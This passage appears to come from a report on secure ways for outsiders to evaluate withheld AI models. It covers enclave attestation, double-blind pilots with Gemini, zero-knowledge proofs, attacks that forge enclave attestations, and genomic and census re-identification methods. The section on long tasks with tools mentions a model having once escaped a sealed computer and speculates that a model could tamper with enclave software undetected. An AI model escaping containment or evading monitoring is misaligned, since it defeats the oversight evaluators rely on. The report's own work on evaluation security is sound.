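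The chip then signs a report of the measurements. It derives its private signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer has published a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. To stop the operator from replaying an old report, the evaluator sends a fresh random number, which the chip must include in the report it signs. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to agree on an encryption key with the enclave, then encrypts the questions so that only that enclave can read them.

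Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. An evaluator checks the GPU's signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares its measurements with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) found that the processor and GPU checks together took about 1.2 seconds.

A signed hash still doesn't show the evaluator what the software does. The software's makers therefore publish the source code and use *reproducible builds*, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Not every evaluator has to compile the code, because if even one person gets a different hash, everyone knows that something is wrong. Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of the software, because chip makers keep that code secret, so users have to trust the chip maker for those layers.

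The software also has to keep the operator out. Trask and colleagues point out that if the software allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the hash. Schambach and colleagues describe a real example. Kubernetes, a popular system for managing groups of computers, lets its administrators open a session inside a protected machine unless the designers prevent it.

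### Two parties in one enclave

These protections shield a customer from the company that runs the computer, but testing a withheld model requires keeping the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer.

Trask and colleagues explain the solution with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. They load it into an enclave, check the attestation and then send in their balances.

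An AI test is harder because the program itself contains secrets. The developer's code for running the model may reveal its architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test rewards. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list might include adding two arrays of numbers but would exclude anything that can send data over a network. The evaluator can't read the developer's hidden code but knows that this code can't send the test questions anywhere.

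OpenMined's PySyft software manages the procedure. Either party can rent the enclave, but the renter gains no special power except to switch the machine off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their code and secret files, and review each other's code. Nothing runs until both approve. They also decide beforehand who will receive the results.

### The pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried this on AI in 2024, in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Neither side risked anything secret, because the pilot used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's test.

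A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, sent their files to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud and got the result. With everybody on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the steps done by people took the rest, about 96 per cent of the time.

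The pilot ran only five questions through GPT-2, which a laptop can do in seconds, so it shows little about technical capacity. It served as practice for the negotiation. Participants found the amount of technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which no developer would accept for a secret model.

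### The pilots with Gemini

In summer 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the method on a model whose weights really were secret. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched that January. Both organisations tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.

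AVERI used questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, so no model had ever processed them. The questions were designed to draw out harmful answers about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its questions itself, so its staff could read them instead of only receiving a total score.

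Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and all its partners, are more careful and admit three gaps.

- **Unseen code.** The engineers found it too hard to run Gemini using only open-source components. Some of Google's own code remained, and nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
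- **Builds that nobody can repeat.** Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes a private signing key, so an outsider can't compile the code and get the same hash.
- **Google in the chain of trust.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Together, these gaps are serious. The paper's case for enclaves depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but in this pilot the cloud provider was also the developer being tested. The 2024 toy pilot was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation.

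The Gemini pilots still protected well against accidental leaks, which are probably more common than deliberate ones. An engineer at Google couldn't have come across AVERI's questions in an ordinary log file, and no automatic system could have added them to a training set. But an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating could have ruled it out only by trusting Google on several points.

The paper contains no scores. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures. Outsiders therefore learned that the method works but nothing about how safe Gemini is. The enclave doesn't change this, because what gets published depends on what the two sides agree. MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google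 DeepMind's. OpenMined's independence is a little less clear, since its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among OpenMined's early funders.

Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 models and had been on general sale for a year, so Google was generous in calling it "frontier class". The questions measured how readily it gives harmful answers, while the disputes about Mythos are about what a model can do. In March 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, as NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

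### Publishing a result that anyone can check

The Gemini pilots left outsiders with nothing to verify. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, designed by a group at Cambridge, that would give them something to check. The enclave computes hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement linking all three hashes to the result. The statement goes into a public log. A customer can later ask for proof that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the one that was tested.

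If the log had to include every run, as OpenSAFELY's does, it would also discourage selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published the best. With a complete log, readers would also see results for the other 26. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta and places the tests before the release of Llama 4.

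Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPUs and little memory, so they stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits. They tested the model on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave, small version | Same processor cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
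| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on ordinary processors without one. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but this matches the figure for ordinary processors without an enclave. The slowdown matters more than the money. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave needs more than six days for a million tokens, whereas the GPU needs about 83 minutes.

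Schnabl and colleagues can prove that the small version came from the full one, but the small version's accuracy was 7.5 points lower. A tester who used it to check a ceiling claim would have measured a weaker model than the one the developer announced, even with a valid certificate.

GPUs with enclaves remove most of this overhead, though estimates of what remains vary widely. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 per cent, citing NVIDIA. Schambach and colleagues ran another copy of Llama 3.1 on the newer H200 GPU and measured an overhead of 35 to 63 per cent of throughput. Data must be encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU, so the overhead is largest when the GPU has little to do between transfers. Their questions were short, and the overhead shrank as they ran more of them at once. Even the higher figure would be tolerable for most evaluators, who spend far more on staff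 and lawyers than on computing.

### Proofs without special hardware

A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* doesn't require trust in a chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then runs the model on a question and supplies a proof that the answer follows from those weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) showed how to combine many such proofs into a proof of a benchmark score, for models as large as a medium-sized transformer (the design behind modern language models).

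Making the proofs is slow. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, report that earlier systems took about 25 seconds to prove an answer from GPT-2 and just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. At that speed, making one proof for each of 1,000 questions would take four and a half days. The same paper presents a much faster method, which prepares its commitment in about 6 milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

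An evaluator could save time by demanding proofs for only some of the answers, chosen after the developer has given them all. If the developer has faked a share *c* of the answers, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one is:

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ

If the developer faked a tenth of the answers, 30 checks would catch it about 96 per cent of the time. Running those checks on Llama 2 would take a little over three hours.

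The proofs keep the model secret but not the test. *NanoZK* (2026), another system of this type, hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer sees each question in plain text. Gong and colleagues also warn that a valid proof ties an answer to whatever weights the developer committed to, not to any outside reference, and doesn't show how much computing produced it. If the developer committed to the weights only after the announcement, they could belong to a different model.

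### Is it the announced model?

Enclaves have the same weakness, because ordinary attestation covers only the software that starts up in the enclave. The weights are loaded afterwards as data, as Gemini's were, and Trask and colleagues don't mention checking them against a hash that Google had published beforehand. An evaluator could verify the program and still test the wrong model, just as Facebook's researchers ran sound code on data that was missing half the users.

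Schnabl and colleagues' method fixes part of this by hashing the weights inside the enclave, which a developer has little reason to refuse. It would have helped in the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview, because evaluators could have compared hashes and known at once that their models differed.

As with a controlled download, the developer would have to publish the hash with its claims, and someone would have to rerun some of the tests to connect the scores to that hash. If the scores match within the expected variation and a customer's copy later has the same hash, outsiders have evidence linking the announced claims to the product. No pilot has yet completed all these steps for a withheld model.

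A model's score depends on its system prompt, settings and filters as well as its weights. Microsoft already offers an enclave service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The testers of Claude Fable 5 could have used a policy like this to check whether a filter stood between them and the model. But such a policy works only if outsiders can inspect everything it lists. The code that AVERI couldn't read in the Gemini pilot could in principle have contained a filter, although there is no sign that it did.

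### Large models

Flash-Lite fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, or at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues expect the leading models to grow beyond trillions of parameters and leave tests that span many machines for later work.

In January 2026 NVIDIA launched the Vera Rubin NVL72, which StorageReview describes as the first system to extend this protection across an entire rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors into one protected area. NVIDIA also advertises up to 98 per cent of normal speed for its protected computing, but that figure is a maximum and doesn't rule out the slowdowns that Schambach and colleagues measured.

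In practice, companies have run much smaller models in enclaves. Google slides from 2026, published by USENIX, describe a working system that analyses how people use AI. It runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and the presenters considered models above 20 billion parameters a significant challenge without GPUs.

Connecting many machines brings new problems. Trask and colleagues warn in their 2024 report that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model's design, even if the messages are encrypted. Each machine also needs its own attestation. In Google's Private AI Compute service, protected machines check one another before exchanging data, but Google compares their measurements with internal reference values, which an outside evaluator would also need.

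### Long tasks with tools

The Gemini test consisted of separate questions and answers. The British institute's test was very different because the model had to use hacking tools to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network.

An evaluator could put the simulated network inside the enclave with the model. That would avoid opening an outside connection, but the whole network would have to fit in the protected machines, and the developer would have to approve the hacking tools without learning too much about the test. The evaluator would also want to change the tools after watching the model fail. New code needs fresh approval, although new questions presumably don't because they are only data. If each revision took the 27 minutes of human time that the 2024 pilot needed, 50 revisions would take more than 22 hours, with both sides present throughout.

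A model that is good at hacking may also attack the enclave's own software, much as Mythos Preview once escaped from a sealed computer. The enclave probably would not detect changes the model made, because it measures software as it loads. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who can log in could change the program after the chip has signed the hash, and a model that broke in could presumably do the same. They also speculate that enclaves would help against such a model, because altering its weights or its surroundings would change the hash and halt the machine. For that to work, the enclave would need additional software that keeps checking for changes.

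There is also a conflict between secrecy and safety. Developers who lend out a model without filters can normally watch the requests for signs of misuse. In a double-blind test they can't, and the evaluator leaves with answers that may include working attacks. A developer might accept this from a government institute but would probably hesitate with a small non-profit. (The answers can also give away information about the model itself.)

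### When the developer owns the building

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and other university researchers reported in *TEE.fail* that they had forged attestations from up-to-date Intel machines to which they had physical access, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running software with no protection, and extracted secret keys from a protected AMD machine. A dishonest operator who could do this could read an evaluator's questions or run a different model while still passing the evaluator's checks.

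The chip makers don't plan to fix this vulnerability to physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no remedy. AMD does fix flaws that an administrator could exploit through software, such as the one described in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

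Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that their main benefit is protection from malicious software on the same machine. Each is right about different customers. A bank that rents a computer from Google mostly worries about hackers and other tenants, and Google has little reason to open up a server to spy on it. But an evaluator testing a Google model in a Google data centre relies on the enclave to protect the test from Google, which has physical access to the server.

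Nobody has suggested that Google tampered with the Gemini pilots, and tampering would have meant risking a great deal over a few safety questions. A company would be more tempted to tamper if a test decided whether it could release its best model.

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. This works well for customers who trust the cloud company. It doesn't help an evaluator if the machine is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer whose claims are being tested has physical access to it.

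The test could instead run in a data centre that belongs to neither side. The developer would then bear more of the risk, because an operator able to defeat the enclave could steal the weights. Some developers may accept this. NVIDIA has announced that Google's customers can run Gemini in their own data centres on NVIDIA hardware with these protections, although Google manages the system. If Google will put Gemini's weights in a hospital or bank, it could also put them in a neutral laboratory.

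Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makes of hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to forge matching results but easier to steal the weights or questions. If an attacker had an independent 5 per cent chance of defeating each of two systems, the chance of forging results on both would be 0.25 per cent, but the chance of stealing secrets from at least one would be about 10 per cent. The chances probably aren't independent, since the TEE.fail researchers defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections with the same equipment.

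## Experiments on what controlled access leaks

Even a perfectly secure enclave has to release test results, and people can infer secrets from those results without breaking in. Geneticists and census statisticians learned this by trying to recover information about individuals from their own published statistics, which most of their colleagues had thought safe.

### Finding one person in a pool of DNA

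Researchers who study the genetics of disease often publish how common each variant was among their patients as a group. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who already has a person's DNA can use these frequencies to tell whether that person was among the patients.

The method compares the person with the study and with a reference population of similar ancestry. For variant *j*, let *Y*ⱼ be the variant's share of the person's own two copies (0, ½ or 1), *M*ⱼ its frequency in the study and *P*ⱼ its frequency in the reference population. The score is:

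*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|

A positive score means that the person resembles the study more than the reference population. A single score is nearly useless because chance differences between the study and the reference population are much larger than one participant's effect on the average. In a study of 1,000 people, for a variant with a frequency of 30 per cent, each participant shifts the average towards their own genes by about 0.0003, while chance differences are about 0.01. But over 50,000 independent variants, the chance differences average out to about 0.00005, and the participant's effect becomes easy to detect.

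Homer and colleagues tested this on real DNA mixtures. In mixtures from more than 40 people, they identified every contributor without falsely identifying anyone else, even when each person supplied only about 0.2 per cent of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, the method also identified contributors' parents and children, so an attacker may need only a relative's DNA.

On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, NIH took the group statistics out of its public databases and made researchers apply for them, as they already did for individual records. In its fact sheet, NIH (2008) said that it knew of nobody who had used the method against its data, and that an attacker would need at least 10,000 of the target's variants and would learn only that the target had been in a particular study, for example as a patient. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad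 Institute in Boston withdrew similar files. However, 140 people and institutions had downloaded the NIH data since January, and NIH could not get those copies back (Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*).

The withdrawal made research harder to check. Journals had required authors to release these statistics partly so that others could judge the data's quality.

NIH made the statistics from most studies public again on 1 November 2018, according to the University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018). The institution that submits a study decides whether it is "sensitive" and should stay restricted, as UCI's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018) explains. According to NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, the agency made the change because in ten years it had not heard of anyone using such statistics to match a person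 to a study, except researchers demonstrating that it was possible. This is fairly reassuring, because journals and other public databases had kept publishing similar statistics throughout, but somebody who secretly looked up a neighbour would have had no reason to report it.

### How harmless answers add up

A genomic Beacon answers only yes or no, so it reveals much less than a table of frequencies. In 2015 the geneticists Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante calculated that an attacker with a copy of someone's genome could still tell whether that person was in a Beacon of 1,000 people by asking 5,000 questions. The attack also works on relatives, and it works despite errors in reading the DNA (ADLM's *Privacy Risks in Genome Sharing Network*).

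For example, suppose a Beacon holds 1,000 people, and the attacker asks only about variants that the target carries and that have a frequency of 0.001. Each person has two copies of their DNA, so the Beacon holds 2,000. If the target is not in the Beacon, the chance that somebody else's DNA produces a yes is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.865

If the target is in the Beacon, the answer is always yes. One yes is therefore only 1/0.865, or about 1.16, times as likely if the target is there, which is hardly evidence at all. But when the variants are independent, these ratios multiply. After 50 yes answers the ratio is:

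(1/0.865)⁵⁰ ≈ 1,400

Together, the answers favour membership by about 1,400 to 1, although each was harmless on its own. A single "no" would have ruled the target out, barring an error in reading the DNA.

The attacker still can't be sure that the target took part. If the study drew its 1,000 participants from a city of a million, the odds before the first question were 999 to 1 against. Fifty yes answers raise the probability to 59 per cent, and another 25 would raise it to 98 per cent.

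A cleverer attacker would ask about the target's rarest variants first. At a frequency of 0.0001, each yes multiplies the odds of membership by 5.5, so five of them are stronger evidence than the 50 answers above. Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a Beacon of about 250 Europeans in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*. With accurate frequencies for that population, they could detect every member using three variants, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. With poorly matched frequencies from East Asia, they needed 36 variants. A later paper, *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, uses summary statistics to reconstruct the genomes themselves.

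How much this matters depends on whose data the Beacon holds. Membership of a general collection reveals little, but one Beacon held data on families from an autism study, so a match meant that the person or a close relative had autism. Finding someone there would have taken nearly 35,000 questions, according to *Some genetic repositories may put private details at risk* (Wright, 2015). A computer could easily have sent that many because users did not have to log in.

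Shringarpure and Bustamante warned the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which runs the Beacon project, before they published. The alliance merged sensitive collections into one large Beacon that doesn't reveal which collection a yes came from, and the autism study joined it. An alliance official told Wright that a yes now means less, but a no means as much as before. Anyone who wants to follow up a yes has to contact the alliance, which checks that they are a researcher. GA4GH's *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* also lists limits on how much information each user can extract and levels of access that require permission.

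### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them about single blocks, which can have just one resident. Before publishing, it swapped some households between places in the data to protect their privacy. It assumed that tables were safer than individual records, so it published tables for every block but released only a 10 per cent sample of records, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

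*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs individual records from the census tables. Its simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. No single table contains the full description, but anyone could put it together by hand. For larger blocks, a computer looks for a list of residents that agrees with every table.

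The Bureau had described an earlier version of this experiment in court, and critics were unimpressed. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, complained that it had no control group. For 46.48 per cent of the reconstructed people, the Bureau had found a real person on the same block with the same age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated random guessing and found that a random age and sex would match somebody on the block 52.6 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone belongs to the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8 per cent of the time. Together these give:

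0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409

So guesswork would have matched 40.9 per cent, almost as many as the reconstruction did. The critics also argued that an intruder could not tell the correct records from the wrong ones.

Muralidhar (2022) similarly objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of lists fit the tables, and that each would attach different names to the records. The Bureau's most alarming figure, about 180 million people correctly identified (58 per cent of the population), came from only one list. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) explains that the figure also depended on the attacker already having the accurate names and addresses from the Bureau's confidential file.

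In response, Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two lists that fit a block's tables could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the lists had to be identical when age was grouped into 38 bands. These blocks are mostly small, averaging about 22 residents, compared with about 114 in the rest. The calculation uses only published tables, so an attacker can also do it and know which records are right. This refutes Muralidhar's objection for nearly a third of the population. Nationally, up to a fifth of the records could still differ in race or ethnicity.

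Abowd and colleagues answer the guessing objection by looking at people whose race and ethnicity differ from those of most of their neighbours. Guessing the majority group would be wrong for all of them. In the blocks they had reconstructed exactly, Abowd and colleagues could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* explains that inferring that a particular resident differs from the block's majority violates that person's privacy, whereas guessing the majority does not, because census tables are supposed to reveal it.

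The Bureau has the better argument about whether its tables leaked, but Ruggles and Van Riper are more persuasive about harm. The census asks for basic facts that are often available from sources such as voter registration, and they doubt anyone would go to so much trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. That may be true, but they didn't try to reconstruct households.

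### What protection does to accuracy

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to statistics so that they would look almost the same with or without any one person. In a simple version for counts, the standard deviation of the noise is:

√2 / *ε*

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 0.5, a count is typically off by about 3 people, which ruins the figure for a block of ten residents but hardly affects the figure for a city of 100,000. The noise also has to grow with the number of questions. If the agency answers 100 questions with the same total protection, the simplest method gives each question a hundredth of *ε*, and each count is then typically off by about 280.

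Ruggles and Van Riper opposed the change because it would put errors into every figure below the state level. Abowd and colleagues compared it with heavier swapping and with withholding tables, and concluded that these alternatives either failed to stop the attack or did more damage to the figures used to draw voting districts. They were defending their own system, but critics who prefer an alternative still need to show that it would stop the same attack.

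Raisaro and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly, on a Beacon with 1,235 people. In one defence, the Beacon answered yes only when at least two people had the variant. This cut the attack's success rate to 20 per cent or less, but the Beacon then gave a false no for 40 per cent of the variants it held. Geneticists would notice these errors, because most of them ask about rare variants. In the logs of a similar public database, 85 per cent of queries concerned variants with a frequency below 0.001. A milder version gave a false no for only 15 per cent of the variants that a single person carried, which made 6 per cent of answers wrong. It kept the attack's success rate below about 35 per cent.

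Their third defence was a *query budget*. Each person in the Beacon starts with a budget of about 3.0 for each user who asks questions. Whenever a person's DNA contributes to a yes, the Beacon deducts an amount that depends on how much the answer reveals. In the example above, each yes deducts −ln(0.865), or about 0.145. After 20 of them, the target's budget is too low for another, and the Beacon leaves the target's DNA out of its answers to that user. The attacker's odds stay at about 18 to 1 instead of reaching 1,400 to 1.

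In simulations based on the database's logs, ordinary users' first 2,000 queries were unaffected. The protection depends on users logging in, keeping to one account and not cooperating. Two attackers who asked about different variants could multiply their results to reach a ratio of more than 300 to 1.

Output checking, the method used in secure research environments, withholds some figures and leaves the rest exact. It works badly if the checker looks at each file alone. Abowd and colleagues could reconstruct the records of 82.9 million people with certainty from 32 sets of tables. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised this to 97.2 million. A checker who saw only those two would have found nothing wrong with them. This is a good reason for the Bureau's rule of adding up everything a research project has released.

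### What can leak from a model

An AI model's success rate contains no information about any individual, so an evaluator can publish it without adding noise. The developer is worried about other leaks, and it can do something about only some of them after they happen.

Leaking the *weights and architecture* would be the worst loss, because nobody can recall a copied file. Even an API can reveal a little about them. In 2024 a group led by Nicholas Carlini recovered part of several commercial models from their API outputs. A language model calculates a score for each of many thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The scores are therefore related, and someone who collects enough of them can work out how long the list is and reconstruct the layer that turns it into scores. That layer is a small part of the model and useless on its own. OpenAI and Google changed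 their APIs to make the attack harder.

The attack depended on detailed token probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens, both of which Bucknall and Trager wanted a research API to provide. Adding noise to the probabilities would hinder thieves, but it would also spoil an evaluator's estimate of how often a model gives a rare, dangerous answer. A developer could sensibly restrict these features to evaluators it has vetted.

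Outsiders can gain access to a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Anyone who steals an evaluator's password can use a model without safeguards until the developer notices and closes the account. A competitor can also train its own model on the outputs, a practice called *distillation*. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. A serious evaluation produces plenty of material for this. The British institute's ten attacks on its simulated network could have left a billion tokens of transcripts. A tight token limit would reduce this risk but also make a dangerous model look weaker.

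*Hazardous test results*, such as working attacks and the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, become somewhat less dangerous once someone fixes the flaw. A tester who only sends prompts sees few *company plans*, but METR's staff saw so much in their eleven weeks at Anthropic that the company cut much of it from the public report. The deeper access gave METR a better answer, but the cuts made it harder for outsiders to check.

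### RUSI's matrix

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to match each kind of access with the risks it creates. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The table shows some of their ratings, and a dash marks a combination they did not rate.

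| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
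| See the training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| See test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Use the computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that an attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

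The matrix is useful because it shows that every kind of access carries some risk and that deeper access isn't worse in every respect. Someone who can only send prompts can still look for ways around the safeguards. But the row on reading internals is too broad. It combines reading the weights with reading the model's activity as it runs, and reading the activity need not give the evaluator a copy of the model. A developer should not refuse the access that Apollo Research wants for detecting sandbagging because of the "high" rating for theft.

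Hurel and colleagues also borrow the access levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but allow less at the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues would let an AL1 evaluator read the model's written reasoning, whereas the RUSI version withholds the raw reasoning until AL2. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "AL1 access" should therefore check that they mean the same version.

Some of the recommended safeguards, such as accounts that expire automatically and hardware keys for logging in, don't hinder the evaluator. Others would interfere with the test. Having developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries could show them what is being tested. A ban on "distillation-style" logging of data, if the contract defines it loosely, could stop evaluators from keeping the transcripts they need to find cheating and scoring errors. A better rule would let evaluators keep the transcripts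 in a secure place but forbid using them to train a model.

### Experiments and real incidents

The experiments show what a skilled attacker could do, not how often anyone tries. After ten years, NIH knew of no real attack on genomic statistics. It has weaker grounds for trusting the scientists it approves to use individual records. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits American agencies, that NIH set up procedures to monitor comprehensively whether researchers follow its security rules. If NIH waits for universities to report their own breaches, it will probably miss some.

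Approved users have broken the rules elsewhere. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had allowed an academic's app to collect its users' data. He then passed the data to the consultancy, which broke Facebook's terms and required no sophisticated mathematics.

The clearest case with an AI model is Meta's LLaMA, which shows the danger of controlled download. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the language model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure. Meta certainly didn't intend it, but someone had to upload the files, so "accidental" is a generous description.

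Most of their other examples involve companies' employees, customers and suppliers:

- US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computers on which Google trains its models.
- Hackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large volumes of data.
- A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone online. It contained guidance on which websites to use in training Anthropic's models. Business Insider, which reported this in July 2025, found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

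These examples suggest, but don't establish, that commercial relationships are a greater source of leaks than outside evaluation. Hurel and colleagues chose them to illustrate types of risk, not to count incidents, and companies have far more customers and suppliers than evaluators. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per organisation with access, and even that would be uncertain for evaluators because there are so few of them. If a developer had lent models to 30 evaluators without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

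The numbers help in judging a developer's reasons for refusing access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations, each with its own staff, passwords and computers to protect. Giving a few more evaluators the same kind of API access would add little to the security risk, unless Anthropic switched off safeguards for them that it kept on for the partners. Security is a much stronger reason for refusing to share the weights, which partners using an API never receive.

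## Records of cost, delay and exclusion

An agency or developer that is willing to trust outsiders still has to decide which ones to admit, how long they wait and who pays. Data facilities publish these terms, so anyone can work out what access costs. AI developers publish much less, and most of the evidence about their terms comes from system cards and news reports.

### American research data centres

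The U.S. Census Bureau runs 37 research data centres, according to its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, revised in February 2026. Another bureau page, which is undated, gives the number as 40.

Researchers who want to use a centre have to wait three times. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, the Bureau takes up to 12 weeks to decide on a proposal. Clearance, which involves fingerprints, a background check and an interview, then takes at least three to four months. After the analysis, output checking takes about six weeks. Together the waits come to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the proposal or do the research.

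Projects that combine data from several agencies can take longer. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) gives those agencies up to 24 weeks to decide, not counting the time the researcher spends answering their comments. If a state government or another body outside the scheme also has to agree, there is no time limit. Most reviews finish early, but a researcher who planned for the full 24 weeks would have to allow ten or eleven months.

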